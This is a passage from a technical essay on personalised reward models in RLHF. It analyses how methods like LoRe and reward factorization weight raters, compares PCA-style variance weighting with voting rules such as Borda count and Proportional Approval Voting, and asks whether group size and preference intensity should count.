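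Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the chosen embedding minus the rejected one, and the columns of $V$ are the basis directions. The paper points out that each rater's weight now depends on how much data they gave.

The difference can decide which disagreement the reward bases capture. Suppose that in the hundred-rater example each of the ninety makes 10 comparisons and each of the ten makes 40. Under LoRe's formula, the ten still have a tenth of the weight. If the developer pools the comparisons, the ten account for 400 of the 1,300, or 31% of the weight. Pooling therefore gives more weight to the views of people who make more comparisons, and those views may differ from the views of people who stop early.

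The last term in the formula increases this effect. It charges every rater the same price for departing from the population, however much data they gave. For weak preferences, a rater's contribution to the choice of basis works out as proportional to

$$n_i \cdot \frac{n_i}{n_i + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ grows with $\lambda_{\text{dev}}$. If the penalty is light, the second factor is close to 1 and doubling a rater's data doubles their weight. If it is heavy, doubling the data nearly quadruples it. A reviewer who sees only the pooled sum would miss this.

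Filtering also affects the weights, because anyone removed gets a weight of zero. Eldagla and colleagues kept only people with at least 50 usable comparisons from Community Alignment, one of their two real datasets. Bose and colleagues dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six dialogues. They also kept only the 40 workers with at least 50 annotations from a dataset of Reddit post summaries, then drew the same number of comparisons from each worker whose data trained the basis. With equal numbers, averaging within raters gives the same weights as pooling.

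Barreto and colleagues get equal weights because their analysis assumes that each of $m$ raters judges $n$ pairs. Their training loss is a plain average over all comparisons, so if a developer uses it on data where some raters judge more pairs than others, each rater's weight is proportional to the number of pairs they judged.

They also derive an upper bound on the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss across the whole population of users, which is relevant to how many raters a developer needs. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed set of raters it never reaches zero, no matter how many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed budget of comparisons, it is lowest when every comparison comes from a freshly drawn rater. Recruiting more raters also makes it more likely that small groups are represented. A random sample of 100 raters has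 a 37% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and no choice of $c_i$ can then help that group. The bound barely reflects this risk, because it concerns the average loss, to which such a small group adds very little.

Shenfeld and colleagues build their basis in two stages, each of which weights people's preferences in its own way. They first arrange the choices in a matrix with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses, with 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 if not, and apply SVD to get a starting point. They then train the basis functions and each rater's weights by minimizing the logistic loss summed over all annotations, so raters who gave more annotations count for more. The starting point still matters because the second stage has many local minima, and where training starts can affect which one it reaches.

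In any implementation, it is worth checking how the first stage codes choices and handles missing judgements. If the choices are coded as 0s and 1s in random order, half of the matrix's total squared size comes from the constant ½, so the leading direction mostly reflects the coding. Coding the choices as −1 and +1 removes the problem. The matrix also has gaps, since nobody judges every pair. If the developer fills them with 0 under the original coding, each missing judgement is treated as a vote for the second response, and raters who judged many pairs stand out for that reason alone.

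An omission made in training also affects which questions a new user gets. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues picks the pairs of responses on which the user's reward is most uncertain, and it calculates this uncertainty from the basis functions. If two responses differ only on something the basis leaves out, the calculated uncertainty is zero and the user never gets that question.

### Signs and averages

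How many basis functions a method needs depends on which weights it allows. LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so every rater's reward function is a weighted average of the basis functions and can't express a preference more extreme than all of them. With one basis function, the only permitted weight is 1, so a rank-1 LoRe model gives everyone the same reward function. To represent a disagreement about length, LoRe needs one function that favours long answers and another that favours short ones. A method that allows negative weights needs only the first, because raters who prefer short answers can have a negative weight on it. Eldagla and colleagues found that, on simulated raters, LoRe needed two basis functions to match their own method with one.

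The heads that Luo and colleagues use have a similar restriction. The weights for a new user are positive and sum to 1, so the implementation includes the negative of every direction. This makes up for the missing negative weights but uses half of the 100 heads.

The population's average also uses a direction of the basis, unless it happens to lie within the span of the disagreements. This is true in Reward Basis Decomposition because the shared and individual parts of the weights pass through the same $V$, although separating them lets a reviewer examine the average on its own. It is also true in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, which has no separate term for the average. The next table shows how many basis functions each arrangement needs to represent all hundred raters exactly.

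| Arrangement | Length and second feature only | Everyone also values accuracy at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred PCA, average stored separately | 2 | 2 |
| Signed weights, average inside the basis | 2 | 3 |
| Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | 3 | 3 |

If two methods both have rank 2, one may therefore include the ten raters' preference while the other has no room for it.

### How the logistic loss treats intensity

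For weak preferences, the logistic loss squares intensity much as PCA does, but it treats strong ones very differently.

Consider a rater whose true reward gap on some comparison is $z$. A basis that can't represent this preference predicts 50%, and the expected loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). A basis that represents it exactly predicts $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the expected loss falls to the entropy of that choice. The gain is the difference:

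$$g(z) = \log 2 + p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For small $z$, the probability $p$ is about $\tfrac12 + z/4$ and the gain is about $z^2/8$. The average gain over comparisons is therefore about one eighth of the squared effect that the matrix $C$ measured in the discussion of prompts. This makes fitting weak preferences with the logistic loss close to running PCA with effects measured on the training comparisons. As $z$ grows, the gain levels off at $\log 2$, because the predicted probability cannot exceed 1.

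| Reward gap $z$ | Choice rate | Gain in nats | Gain relative to $z=1$ | $z^2$ relative to $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.33 | 2.95 | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.60 | 5.4 | 16 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.69 | 6.2 | No limit |

Small groups with strong preferences lose most from this. Suppose each of the same hundred raters makes one comparison between responses that differ by one unit on both features, in independent directions, and a rank-1 basis with signed weights and no separate average has to be either length or the second feature. Choosing length gains 90 × 0.111 = 10.0 nats. Choosing the second feature gains $10g(b)$, which can never exceed 6.9 nats. The ten therefore never come first under the logistic loss with equal weights, whereas under PCA they did once $b$ passed 3.16, or 3 without centring.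 In this setup, a group that makes up less than about 14% of the raters can't displace the others, however consistently its members choose.

Pooling the comparisons changes the answer. If the ten made 40 comparisons each and the ninety made 10 each, the totals are 99.8 nats for length and $400\,g(b)$ for the second feature, so the second feature comes first once $b$ exceeds about 1.64. In this case, how much data people contribute matters more than how strongly they feel.

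These figures compare only the two feature axes. In this simple design, a direction halfway between them gains the average of the two totals, so it can't beat both. But if the ten also liked long answers, or if responses differed by varying amounts, a mixed direction might beat both axes, and a reviewer would have to find the best direction numerically.

The cap on intensity applies only if the logistic loss selects the basis. Some developers might instead fit a reward vector for each rater and then run PCA on the vectors, which again weights raters by the square of their intensity. The fitted intensities are also hard to trust. With four comparisons on a feature, a rater whose true gap is 1 has a 29% chance of choosing the same way every time. If that happens, the best-fitting weight is infinite, so the weight passed to PCA depends on the penalty on large weights and on when the developer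 stopped training.

Penalties matter in joint training too, because a strong preference needs a large weight. Eldagla and colleagues penalise the size of each rater's personal reward direction, so a larger departure from the population is penalised more in any basis. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the raters' weights but not the basis functions. Unless something else limits the basis functions, training can enlarge them and shrink the weights to match, so the penalty does little to restrain rewards.

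### Choosing the rank by prediction

Cross-validation avoids the explained-variance cut-offs discussed earlier but still averages over raters. Bose and colleagues try ranks from 2 to 50 and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons. Suppose another basis function would capture a preference held by one rater in a hundred and raise accuracy for that rater from 50% to 73%. Overall average accuracy would rise by 0.23 points. But every other rater would also have one more weight to estimate from the same few comparisons, and a small loss of accuracy among them would cancel the gain. The rule would then choose the smaller basis, despite the 23-point gain for that one rater.

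### Checklist

A reviewer should read the training code as well as the paper, since the two may differ. Besides the preprocessing fault, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code had an optional penalty, absent from the published objective, that pulls the basis towards a reference direction. This direction was supposed to be the original model's reward head, but the code took it from an unrelated internal layer.

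1. Find the unit of weighting. Multiply the factor in front of each rater's loss by their number of comparisons, and add up the results by group. Include the people whom filters removed, at zero. If the method ignores raters' identities, replace the choices with coin tosses and run it again. A basis that hardly changes describes the responses rather than the people.
2. Check the limits on the mixing weights. If they can't be negative, count how many basis functions a single two-sided dispute uses up. If they must also sum to 1, check whether any basis function is as extreme as the most intense raters.
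3. Check what the method subtracts before it looks for directions. It may be the average reward vector, the average chosen-minus-rejected difference, or nothing. Then find out whether the population's average takes up a place in the basis.
4. Identify the loss that selects the directions. Squared error rewards intensity without limit, while the logistic loss caps it. Look for penalties on large weights, and for a PCA step before or after the main training.
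5. Find the rule that set the rank, and whose errors it averages. Rerun it with one more basis function and report the change for each group separately.

The answers for the methods above, with the exception of reward features, are as follows.

| Method | Unit of weighting | Mixing weights | Average | Loss that selects the basis | Rank rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Reward Models (Luo and colleagues) | Comparison, whoever made it | Positive, sum to 1, with negatives of all heads added | Subtracts the mean chosen-minus-rejected difference | Squared error | First 50 directions by variance |
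| LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Rater | Non-negative, sum to 1 | Inside the basis | Logistic | Cross-validation |
| Reward Basis Decomposition (Eldagla and colleagues) | Comparison, with an equal penalty per rater | Signed | Separate term, but inside the basis | Logistic with penalties | Fixed in advance, several values tried |
| Reward factorization (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Comparison | Signed | Inside the basis | Squared error to start, then logistic with a penalty | Point where explained variance levels off |
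| Weights to words (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Reasons from a language model | Signed | Not used to choose directions | None; a language model picks the themes | Fixed at 10 or 15 |

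## Comparing variance weighting with voting rules

Unequal weights matter only if raters are competing for something, and a defender of reward bases can argue that they aren't. People need a vote when everyone has to live with one outcome, but a personalised model gives each rater their own weights and therefore their own reward function, so Ana gets long answers and Ben gets short ones.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation in much this way, as treating each user as having a unique reward function. The defence works only for preferences within the basis. If the basis contains only length, no weight on length can express what the ten raters in the hundred-rater example want. All raters share one basis with K places, so including one direction means leaving out another. Choosing the basis is therefore a collective choice,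 more like deciding which questions go on a ballot than deciding the answers.

The defence is correct that raters don't lose out to people with the opposite preference. Ana and Ben have opposite preferences about length, but both gain when the basis includes it. Raters lose out when the basis leaves out their disagreement in favour of one among other people, and they then get the population's average preference on it. A developer could avoid this competition by making K large enough to cover every disagreement, but a few comparisons per rater can't determine that many weights.

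### What each rule counts

Voting rules and variance weighting are easiest to compare when each must choose one direction for the hundred raters. Suppose each rater supports the feature they care about. A majority rule counts the raters who support each feature. A utilitarian sum multiplies that count by the intensity of their preference, and variance weighting multiplies it by intensity squared. The table measures intensity from zero to keep the numbers simple.

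| Rule | Score for length | Score for second feature | Second feature wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 90 | 10 | Never |
| Heads × intensity | 90 | 10b | b > 9 |
| Heads × intensity² | 90 | 10b² | b > 3 |

Centring moves the last threshold to 3.16. The logistic loss behaves like the method in the last row when preferences are weak. Because it caps intensity, it comes close to weighting each rater equally among raters who nearly always follow their preference.

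Variance weighting also treats opposing preferences differently from voting rules. In a decision between long and short answers, the 45 raters on each side cancel out, so a majority vote and a utilitarian sum both end in a tie. Squaring removes the signs, so under variance weighting both groups add to the weight on length. Variance weighting can therefore rank disagreements by size, but it can't determine which side should win.

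A utilitarian sum also needs the strength of people's preferences, which pooled choices don't reveal. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues explains that populations with different average rewards can produce the same choice rates. For example, suppose a quarter of raters have a reward gap of +4 in favour of one response and the rest have a gap of −0.67. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose that response about 50% of the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent, yet the average gap is about +0.5. The survey also reports that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, so methods that record who made each choice keep information about intensity that pooling loses.

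### Borda count in ordinary reward models

A developer who trains a single reward model on everyone's choices also uses a voting rule, Borda count, usually without meaning to. An option gets one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with 23 voters and three options.

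| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

C gets 2 × 6 + 13 = 25 points from six first places and 13 second places. B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Other reputable rules give different winners. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, so C is removed and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which resolves cycles by dropping the narrowest majority, gives B.

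Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate against its rivals equals its actual one. Responses with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so the rewards rank responses by actual average win rate, which is the Borda order. For the 23 voters, the fitted rewards are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. The model therefore predicts that a voter picks C over B 51% of the time, although 13 of the 23 prefer B.

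The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give every response any score. It also assumes that the developer uses the pooled labels unchanged. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note that if the developer first replaces each pair's labels with the majority's choice, the rule becomes Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

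Borda count reflects the strength of people's preferences only through ranks. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile when each rater's utilities are used to rank all the responses. They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 0.1 in utility from an answer that mentions the grants and 20% gain 3, mentioning them raises average utility by 0.52. But if raters always pick the answer they prefer, the answer without the grants wins 80% of comparisons. When raters choose less consistently, their choice rates reveal some of the strength of their preferences, but once a preference is strong enough that they always choose the same way, making it stronger doesn't change those rates.

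Borda count and variance weighting can favor different features given the same raters. Suppose four answers combine long or short with high or low on the second feature, and the hundred raters always follow their preferences and split evenly when indifferent. The two answers that are high on the second feature each win 53% of their comparisons, and the other two each win 47%. A pooled reward model therefore rewards the second feature, which the ten raters want and nobody opposes, and ignores length, which has no net support. A rank-1 basis keeps length and drops the second feature, because variance weighting favors the features on which raters' preferences are most spread out.

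### Making the vote explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule openly. One of their proposals is to train a model of each person's preferences and then apply a social choice rule to the predicted preferences of a representative sample. Developers can apply the rule during training or whenever a user sends a prompt. They can then test the rule against standard requirements.

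One such requirement is anonymity, which means that the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Variance weighting meets this requirement because PCA gives the same directions whatever order the raters are in. Conitzer and colleagues read anonymity as also ruling out weighted voting, in which some people's votes count for more. Variance weighting ignores who the raters are, but raters far from the average still count for more, which someone who audits only how the system treats identities would miss.

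Another concern is strategic voting. In their example, two evaluators rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0 instead, the third lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the rating they wanted, but the median stays at 6. Squaring increases the incentive to exaggerate. If the ten raters answer every comparison on the second feature the same way, their fitted rewards grow, and their weight grows with the square of those rewards. The logistic loss limits how much they can gain.

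Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test what happens when the reward function must be linear in the features, as it is in most reward bases. They use two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one response to another, the collective ranking must do the same.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the rule must return that ranking.

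They prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both. Borda count respects unanimous preferences, so the failure to respect them comes from requiring the reward function to be linear.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, reduce the problem to one rater and three responses. To put numbers on their example, suppose the responses have features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−0.01, 0.01), and the rater's reward vector is (0.1, 1). The rater scores them 0.1, 0 and 0.009, and so prefers C to B. If the fitted vector must have length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.004), which ranks C below B. Both comparisons with A involve a large difference on the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all of the vector's limited length on that feature and misranks B and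 C, which differ only slightly.

Disagreement among raters has a similar effect even without an explicit limit. When raters split on a pair, the loss penalises large reward gaps in either direction. The fit then favours comparisons that are common or involve large differences, much as variance weighting favours disagreements that are common or intense.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. Under further assumptions, they show that it holds for linear rewards when the compared responses differ equally in all directions and by equal amounts. Even then, the fit can violate pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues instead construct a different rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*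 (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates them less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model does.

A reward basis can break Pareto optimality in a simpler way. Centred PCA drops any preference that all raters hold equally. If the developer doesn't add the average back, the model gives the same reward to an accurate answer and an inaccurate one, even though every rater prefers accuracy.

### Directions as seats on a committee

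Choosing a basis is most like electing a committee, because it means picking K directions to serve the same people, while most voting rules pick one winner or a ranking. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) studies elections in which each voter approves any number of candidates and a rule fills k seats. The simplest rule, approval voting, seats the candidates with the most approvals. If 51% of voters approve the same k candidates, those candidates take every seat, and the other 49% may get no candidate they approve.

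Aziz and colleagues propose a minimum standard called justified representation. When n voters elect a committee of k members, the standard requires that in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some candidate in common, at least one voter must approve of someone on the committee.

For a reward basis, the candidates are directions and there are K seats. A rater approves a direction if their reward along it differs noticeably from the average. Ana and Ben therefore both approve length, although they have opposite preferences about it. A group is cohesive if its members need the same direction, even if they agree about nothing.

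Suppose K = 10 and there are 100 raters. Ninety of them disagree about ten features that are essentially uncorrelated. On each feature, half of the ninety are at +0.5, half are at −0.5, and the other ten raters are at 0, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Those ten raters have b = 1 on an eleventh feature, to which the ninety are indifferent, and its variance is 0.09. PCA therefore gives all ten seats to the disputed features. The ten raters are exactly 1/K of the voters and share a candidate, but the basis contains no feature they care about, so it fails justified representation.

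This happens because the variance explained by a set of perpendicular directions is the sum of their separate variances. The ninety's tenth dispute therefore adds as much to the total as their first, even though the ninety already have nine seats and the ten have none.

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) instead gives diminishing returns. A voter contributes 1 point for the first approved candidate on the committee, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the one after that, and so on. A tenth dispute then adds 90 × 1/10 = 9 points, while the ten raters' feature adds 10 × 1 = 10, so the feature takes the last seat.

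| Basis | Explained variance | Ninety retain | Ten retain | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten disputes | 96.2% | 99.6% | 0% | 263.6 |
| Nine disputes and the second feature | 90.4% | 90.0% | 100% | 264.6 |

The margin is narrow because the group is only just large enough. If nine raters held the preference and 91 had the disputes, the tenth dispute would score 9.1 against 9 and take the seat. Aziz and colleagues prove that PAV always satisfies justified representation. Finding the winning committee is computationally hard in general, but here a developer would have only 11 committees to compare. A faster version that fills one seat at a time gives the same result here, but it can fail justified representation when there are many seats.

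A stronger standard, extended justified representation, entitles larger groups to more representation. If a group makes up at least ℓ/k of the voters and its members all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one member must have ℓ approved candidates on the committee. For thirty raters who share three features, this means at least one must approve three of the ten chosen directions, but the others may approve fewer. *Optimal Average Satisfaction and Extended Justified Representation in Polynomial Time* (2017) reports that the standard guarantees group members an average of (ℓ − 1)/2 approved candidates on the committee, which is one for these raters. According to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), PAV guarantees an average above ℓ − 1, which is more than two for these raters.

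These guarantees are weaker for minorities who share some tastes with everyone else. Suppose one of the ten disputes is about length, and the ten raters also like long answers enough to approve that direction. A basis with all ten disputes then satisfies justified representation, because the ten raters approve one of its directions. PAV also drops the feature that distinguishes these raters. Since they already have one approved direction, the feature would add only 10 × 1/2 = 5 points, while the last dispute adds 9. Both standards count how many directions a rater can use, regardless of whether those directions cover what sets the rater apart.

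The analogy is also limited because approval ballots don't record how strong a preference is, so someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as approval. PCA also has no fixed list of candidates, because it can choose any direction, including one that partly serves two groups. A developer who wants to use PAV therefore has to draw up a list of candidate directions first. Alternatively, they can apply diminishing returns to each rater's retained variance, so that each further gain for the same rater counts for less, as in rules such as Nash welfare.

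Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, select complete reward functions instead of directions. They look for a small weighted set in which, for any two responses, the weighted share of functions that score the first higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This counts each annotator equally and doesn't require their identities. They prove that the number of functions needed to reduce the average squared error to ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε.

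Small groups can still go unrepresented because the error is squared and averaged. A set that ignored a tenth of the annotators and represented the rest perfectly would be off by at most 0.1 on any pair, so its average squared error would be at most 0.01. The researchers also show that one can remove the functions that disagree most with the population with only a limited loss of calibration. They intend this to exclude extreme views, but one can't tell an extreme view from an ordinary minority view by its disagreement with the population alone.

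### Voting over a fixed basis

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman combines a reward basis with the kind of explicit vote that Conitzer and colleagues recommend. A language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's personalised reward model ranks them, and a social choice rule selects one from those rankings. New jurors join as society's values change, but the basis stays fixed.

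Freedman specified the basis for the experiments by hand. Its six directions (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) come from a questionnaire on moral attitudes, and every response has a score from −2 to 2 on each. The jurors are simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with two camps in each century. For instance, three quarters of the 16th-century jurors are traditionalists who put heavy weight on authority and purity, while 70% of the 21st-century jurors are progressives who favour care and equality. Freedman estimated each juror's weights from simulated comparisons. The resulting models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the jurors' true reward functions.

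Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, choosing among ten responses to each. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and applied four voting rules: plurality (which counts only first places), instant runoff, Borda count and Copeland's rule. The next table identifies by number the response that won most often.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda and Copeland |
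|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (Borda: 1) | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 (Borda and Copeland: 4) | 3 | 3 |

Jury composition mattered. On gender equality, each century's jury chose a different response under every voting rule. On the first two questions, the mixed jury's choice depended on the rule. Plurality and instant runoff gave the 16th century's answer, while Borda and Copeland gave the 20th century's. A likely reason is that the 16th-century jurors agreed most with each other and so concentrated their first-place rankings on one response. Borda favours widely acceptable compromises, and the 20th century's values lay between the other two.

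Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups. All four rules agreed in seven of nine cases for single-century juries, but in only one of three for mixed juries. This evidence is thin, because the 20th-century jurors disagreed almost as much as the mixed ones did (the average rank correlation between jurors was about 0.08, against 0.01 to 0.06 for the mixed juries), yet all four rules agreed on all three of their questions. The two single-century cases in which the rules diverged both came from the 21st-century jury, whose members agreed with each other more. Chance in drawing the jury also affected the results, since the mixed jury's most frequent winner on marriage under instant runoff won only 41% of the draws.

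Freedman prefers instant runoff because it is independent of clones, meaning that adding a near-copy of a candidate can't change which other candidate wins. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48%. Independence of clones is useful because language models often write several versions of the same answer.

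As in Carla's case, no voting rule can restore a preference that the basis has dropped. The experiments couldn't have shown this, because the simulated jurors' true preferences lie entirely within the six directions. Suppose the hundred raters form a jury and the basis contains only length. The ten have no preference about length, but estimates from a few comparisons are rarely exactly zero, so each of the ten gets a small positive or negative weight by chance. Freedman notes that a juror's ballot depends on the direction of their weights and not on their size, because ballots record only rankings. The ten's tiny weights therefore become full votes for long or short answers. If the ninety split 45 to 45, these ten random votes decide the dispute about length, and no ballot reflects the feature that the ten care about.

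An answer can lose a vote even when every juror prefers it. Suppose 30 new jurors have all come to value the second feature at 1 after the developer learned the length-only basis. Sixteen of them slightly prefer long answers, at +0.1, and 14 slightly prefer short ones, at −0.1. They vote between a long answer without the second feature and a short answer with it. All 30 prefer the short answer, but their ballots come from reward models that measure only length, so the long answer wins by 16 votes to 14. With two candidates, plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland all follow the majority of ballots, so switching between these rules doesn't change the result.

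This limits what the method can promise about tracking changing values. Freedman proposes a jury made up of people recruited over the last ω periods and bounds the distance between its values and the current population's. The bound adds up the error in jurors' estimated weights, the error from sampling a finite jury, and a term for outdated jurors:

$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Here δ is the most that the population's values can shift in one period. The bound uses the closest approximation to each person's preferences that the fixed basis allows. If people change their minds only about something outside the basis, δ can be zero and the bound does not reflect the change.

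Freedman also suggests choosing jurors so that sufficiently large groups are guaranteed representation, and choosing calibration questions that capture how values have shifted. Neither step is enough while the basis stays fixed. In the last example, people with the missing preference already make up the whole jury, and better questions would reveal a preference that their reward models have no weight for.

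## Deciding whether group size and intensity should count

A developer has to justify the basis, because neither a better voting rule nor better questions can restore a preference that the basis lacks. Under PCA, a group's weight is its share of the raters times the square of its preference intensity. This formula combines judgements that a developer could make separately: whether larger groups should count for more, whether stronger preferences should count for more, whether strength should be squared, and whether the measured strengths mean the same thing for different people.

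### Counting people

The argument for counting group size is that when a basis has one place left and two groups hold equally strong preferences, giving the place to the larger group's preference helps more people. In the hundred-rater example with $b = 1$, the place would go to length, as it does under PCA.

Centring strengthens the argument. Variance measures deviations from the average, so it gives people more weight the worse the average would serve them, which is sensible for a basis to do.

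*Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010), a survey of ways to combine income, health and other parts of a good life into one number, describes a poverty index by Desai and Shah that gives rare problems more weight. The index weights each kind of deprivation by the share of people who don't suffer from it, on the theory that people feel a lack more keenly when most others don't share it. If a share $p$ of people lack a refrigerator, each of them gets a weight of $1-p$ for it, so the refrigerator adds $p(1-p)$ to the population's average score. PCA gives the same factor when people split into two camps with shares $p$ and $1-p$. Each member of a small group can therefore count for more than each member of a large one, even though the small group as a whole counts for less.

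Some claims don't depend on how many people make them. Suppose the second feature is whether answers avoid slurs against the ten raters' religion. Most people would say the ten are owed this however few they are. But such a right may not belong in the basis, because a basis exists to let a model treat people differently. A fixed rule for all answers would protect the ten more reliably than a learned direction.

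Need is harder to handle with a fixed rule. A rater who uses a screen reader may pick plain text over tables no more consistently than another rater picks short answers over long ones. Yet a wrong guess may leave the first rater unable to use the answer, while it only slightly annoys the second. The comparisons record only which answer each rater chose, so a developer who wants to count need has to collect information about it separately.

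A group's claim to fair representation depends on whether its size reaches a threshold. Under the committee standards discussed earlier, a tenth of the raters can claim one of ten places even if every other place serves a larger group, but a hundredth of the raters can't, however much they need it. Rights, needs and claims to representation protect different groups, so a developer who says only that the basis should protect minorities has not yet decided which ones to protect. Being small also doesn't create a claim by itself, since a few raters who enjoy answers that demean other people are a minority too.

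### Squaring intensity

A utilitarian adds up benefits, so a preference that is ten times as strong counts ten times as much, whereas PCA squares the strength and counts it a hundred times as much. The usual reasons for squaring are mathematical. Squared errors add up by Pythagoras' theorem, and the best directions are quick to compute, but neither fact justifies giving one person a hundred times as much weight as another.

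A better reason comes from what a model does with a reward. Suppose a response can vary by degrees along some feature. Let $x$ be its distance from a default answer, and suppose that moving this far lowers the answer's value by $x^2/2$, because answers far from the default get worse in other respects. A rater whose reward is $u$ per unit of distance gains $ux - x^2/2$, which is largest at $x = u$, where it equals $u^2/2$. A rater with twice the reward per unit gets an answer that moves twice as far, and each unit is worth twice as much to them, so their benefit is four times as large.

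If the model works from an estimate $\hat u$, it chooses $x = \hat u$, and the rater loses

$$\frac{u^2}{2} - \left(u\hat u - \frac{\hat u^2}{2}\right) = \frac{(u - \hat u)^2}{2}$$

Summed over features and raters, this is half the total squared error that PCA minimises. Under these assumptions, a utilitarian who counts everyone's benefit linearly would choose the same basis as PCA. RLHF roughly fits these assumptions, because developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, and a larger reward then moves it further.

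The argument for squaring fails when responses can't vary by degrees. Suppose a model has only two answers to choose from, which differ by one unit on a single feature, and it chooses at random if the basis lacks that feature. Including the feature then raises each rater's reward by half the gap between the two answers on average, which is linear in intensity. For the hundred raters, this gives the utilitarian threshold of $b = 9$, whereas PCA switches to the second feature at 3.16. When $b$ is between those values, squaring picks the ten raters' feature, while summing benefits would pick the ninety's. An answer's length varies by degrees, but whether it follows a religious rule is closer to yes or no, so the case for squaring is weaker for the kind of feature that small groups may care about most.

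Squaring also penalises large individual errors more than a linear rule would, which one could defend as a way to help the people whom the model serves worst. An error of 3 for one rater, for example, counts as much as errors of 1 for nine raters. But an error can be large only if the rater's rewards are large, so PCA gives little weight to someone with weak preferences, even if the model gets all of them wrong.

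### What a large reward measures

These arguments all assume that a reward of 2 for one person means twice as much benefit as a reward of 1 for another. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that such comparisons make sense. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the problem with two drinkers. Alice's preferences give a scale for comparing coffee with tea, and Bob's give one for comparing beer with vodka, but each scale has an arbitrary unit, so the scales can't show whether Alice's gap is twice as large as Bob's. They add that people nevertheless seem able to make such comparisons in daily life.

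Reward gaps in the Bradley–Terry model measure how consistently people choose, so they don't provide a common unit for how strongly people care. If a rater's true strength of preference is $s$ and the random error in their judgements has size $t$, the fitted gap is $s/t$. Suppose all hundred raters care equally about their own feature, but the ten read more carefully and make errors a quarter as large. Their fitted reward is then 4 where the others have 1, and a rank-1 basis drops the dispute about length because the ten read more carefully.

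Numerical ratings have a similar problem. If one rater uses scores from 1 to 10 and another with the same opinions stays between 4 and 7, the first has three times the spread and nine times the weight. Strategic exaggeration can also inflate rewards.

Careful reading and scale use tend to multiply all of a rater's rewards by about the same factor, so the ratio between a rater's weights on length and formality can be trustworthy even when their overall size isn't. A developer can look for this effect by showing raters some pairs twice, or by including pairs on unrelated features. If the ten are also unusually consistent on these pairs, carefulness probably accounts for part of their $b$. The check isn't conclusive, since some people may be consistent about everything because they care about everything. Exaggeration is harder to detect because a rater can exaggerate on one feature alone.

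An outside measure of how strongly raters feel, such as how long they would wait for the answer they prefer, might help, but it would also be difficult to compare across raters because waiting a minute is harder for some people than for others.

### Equal say

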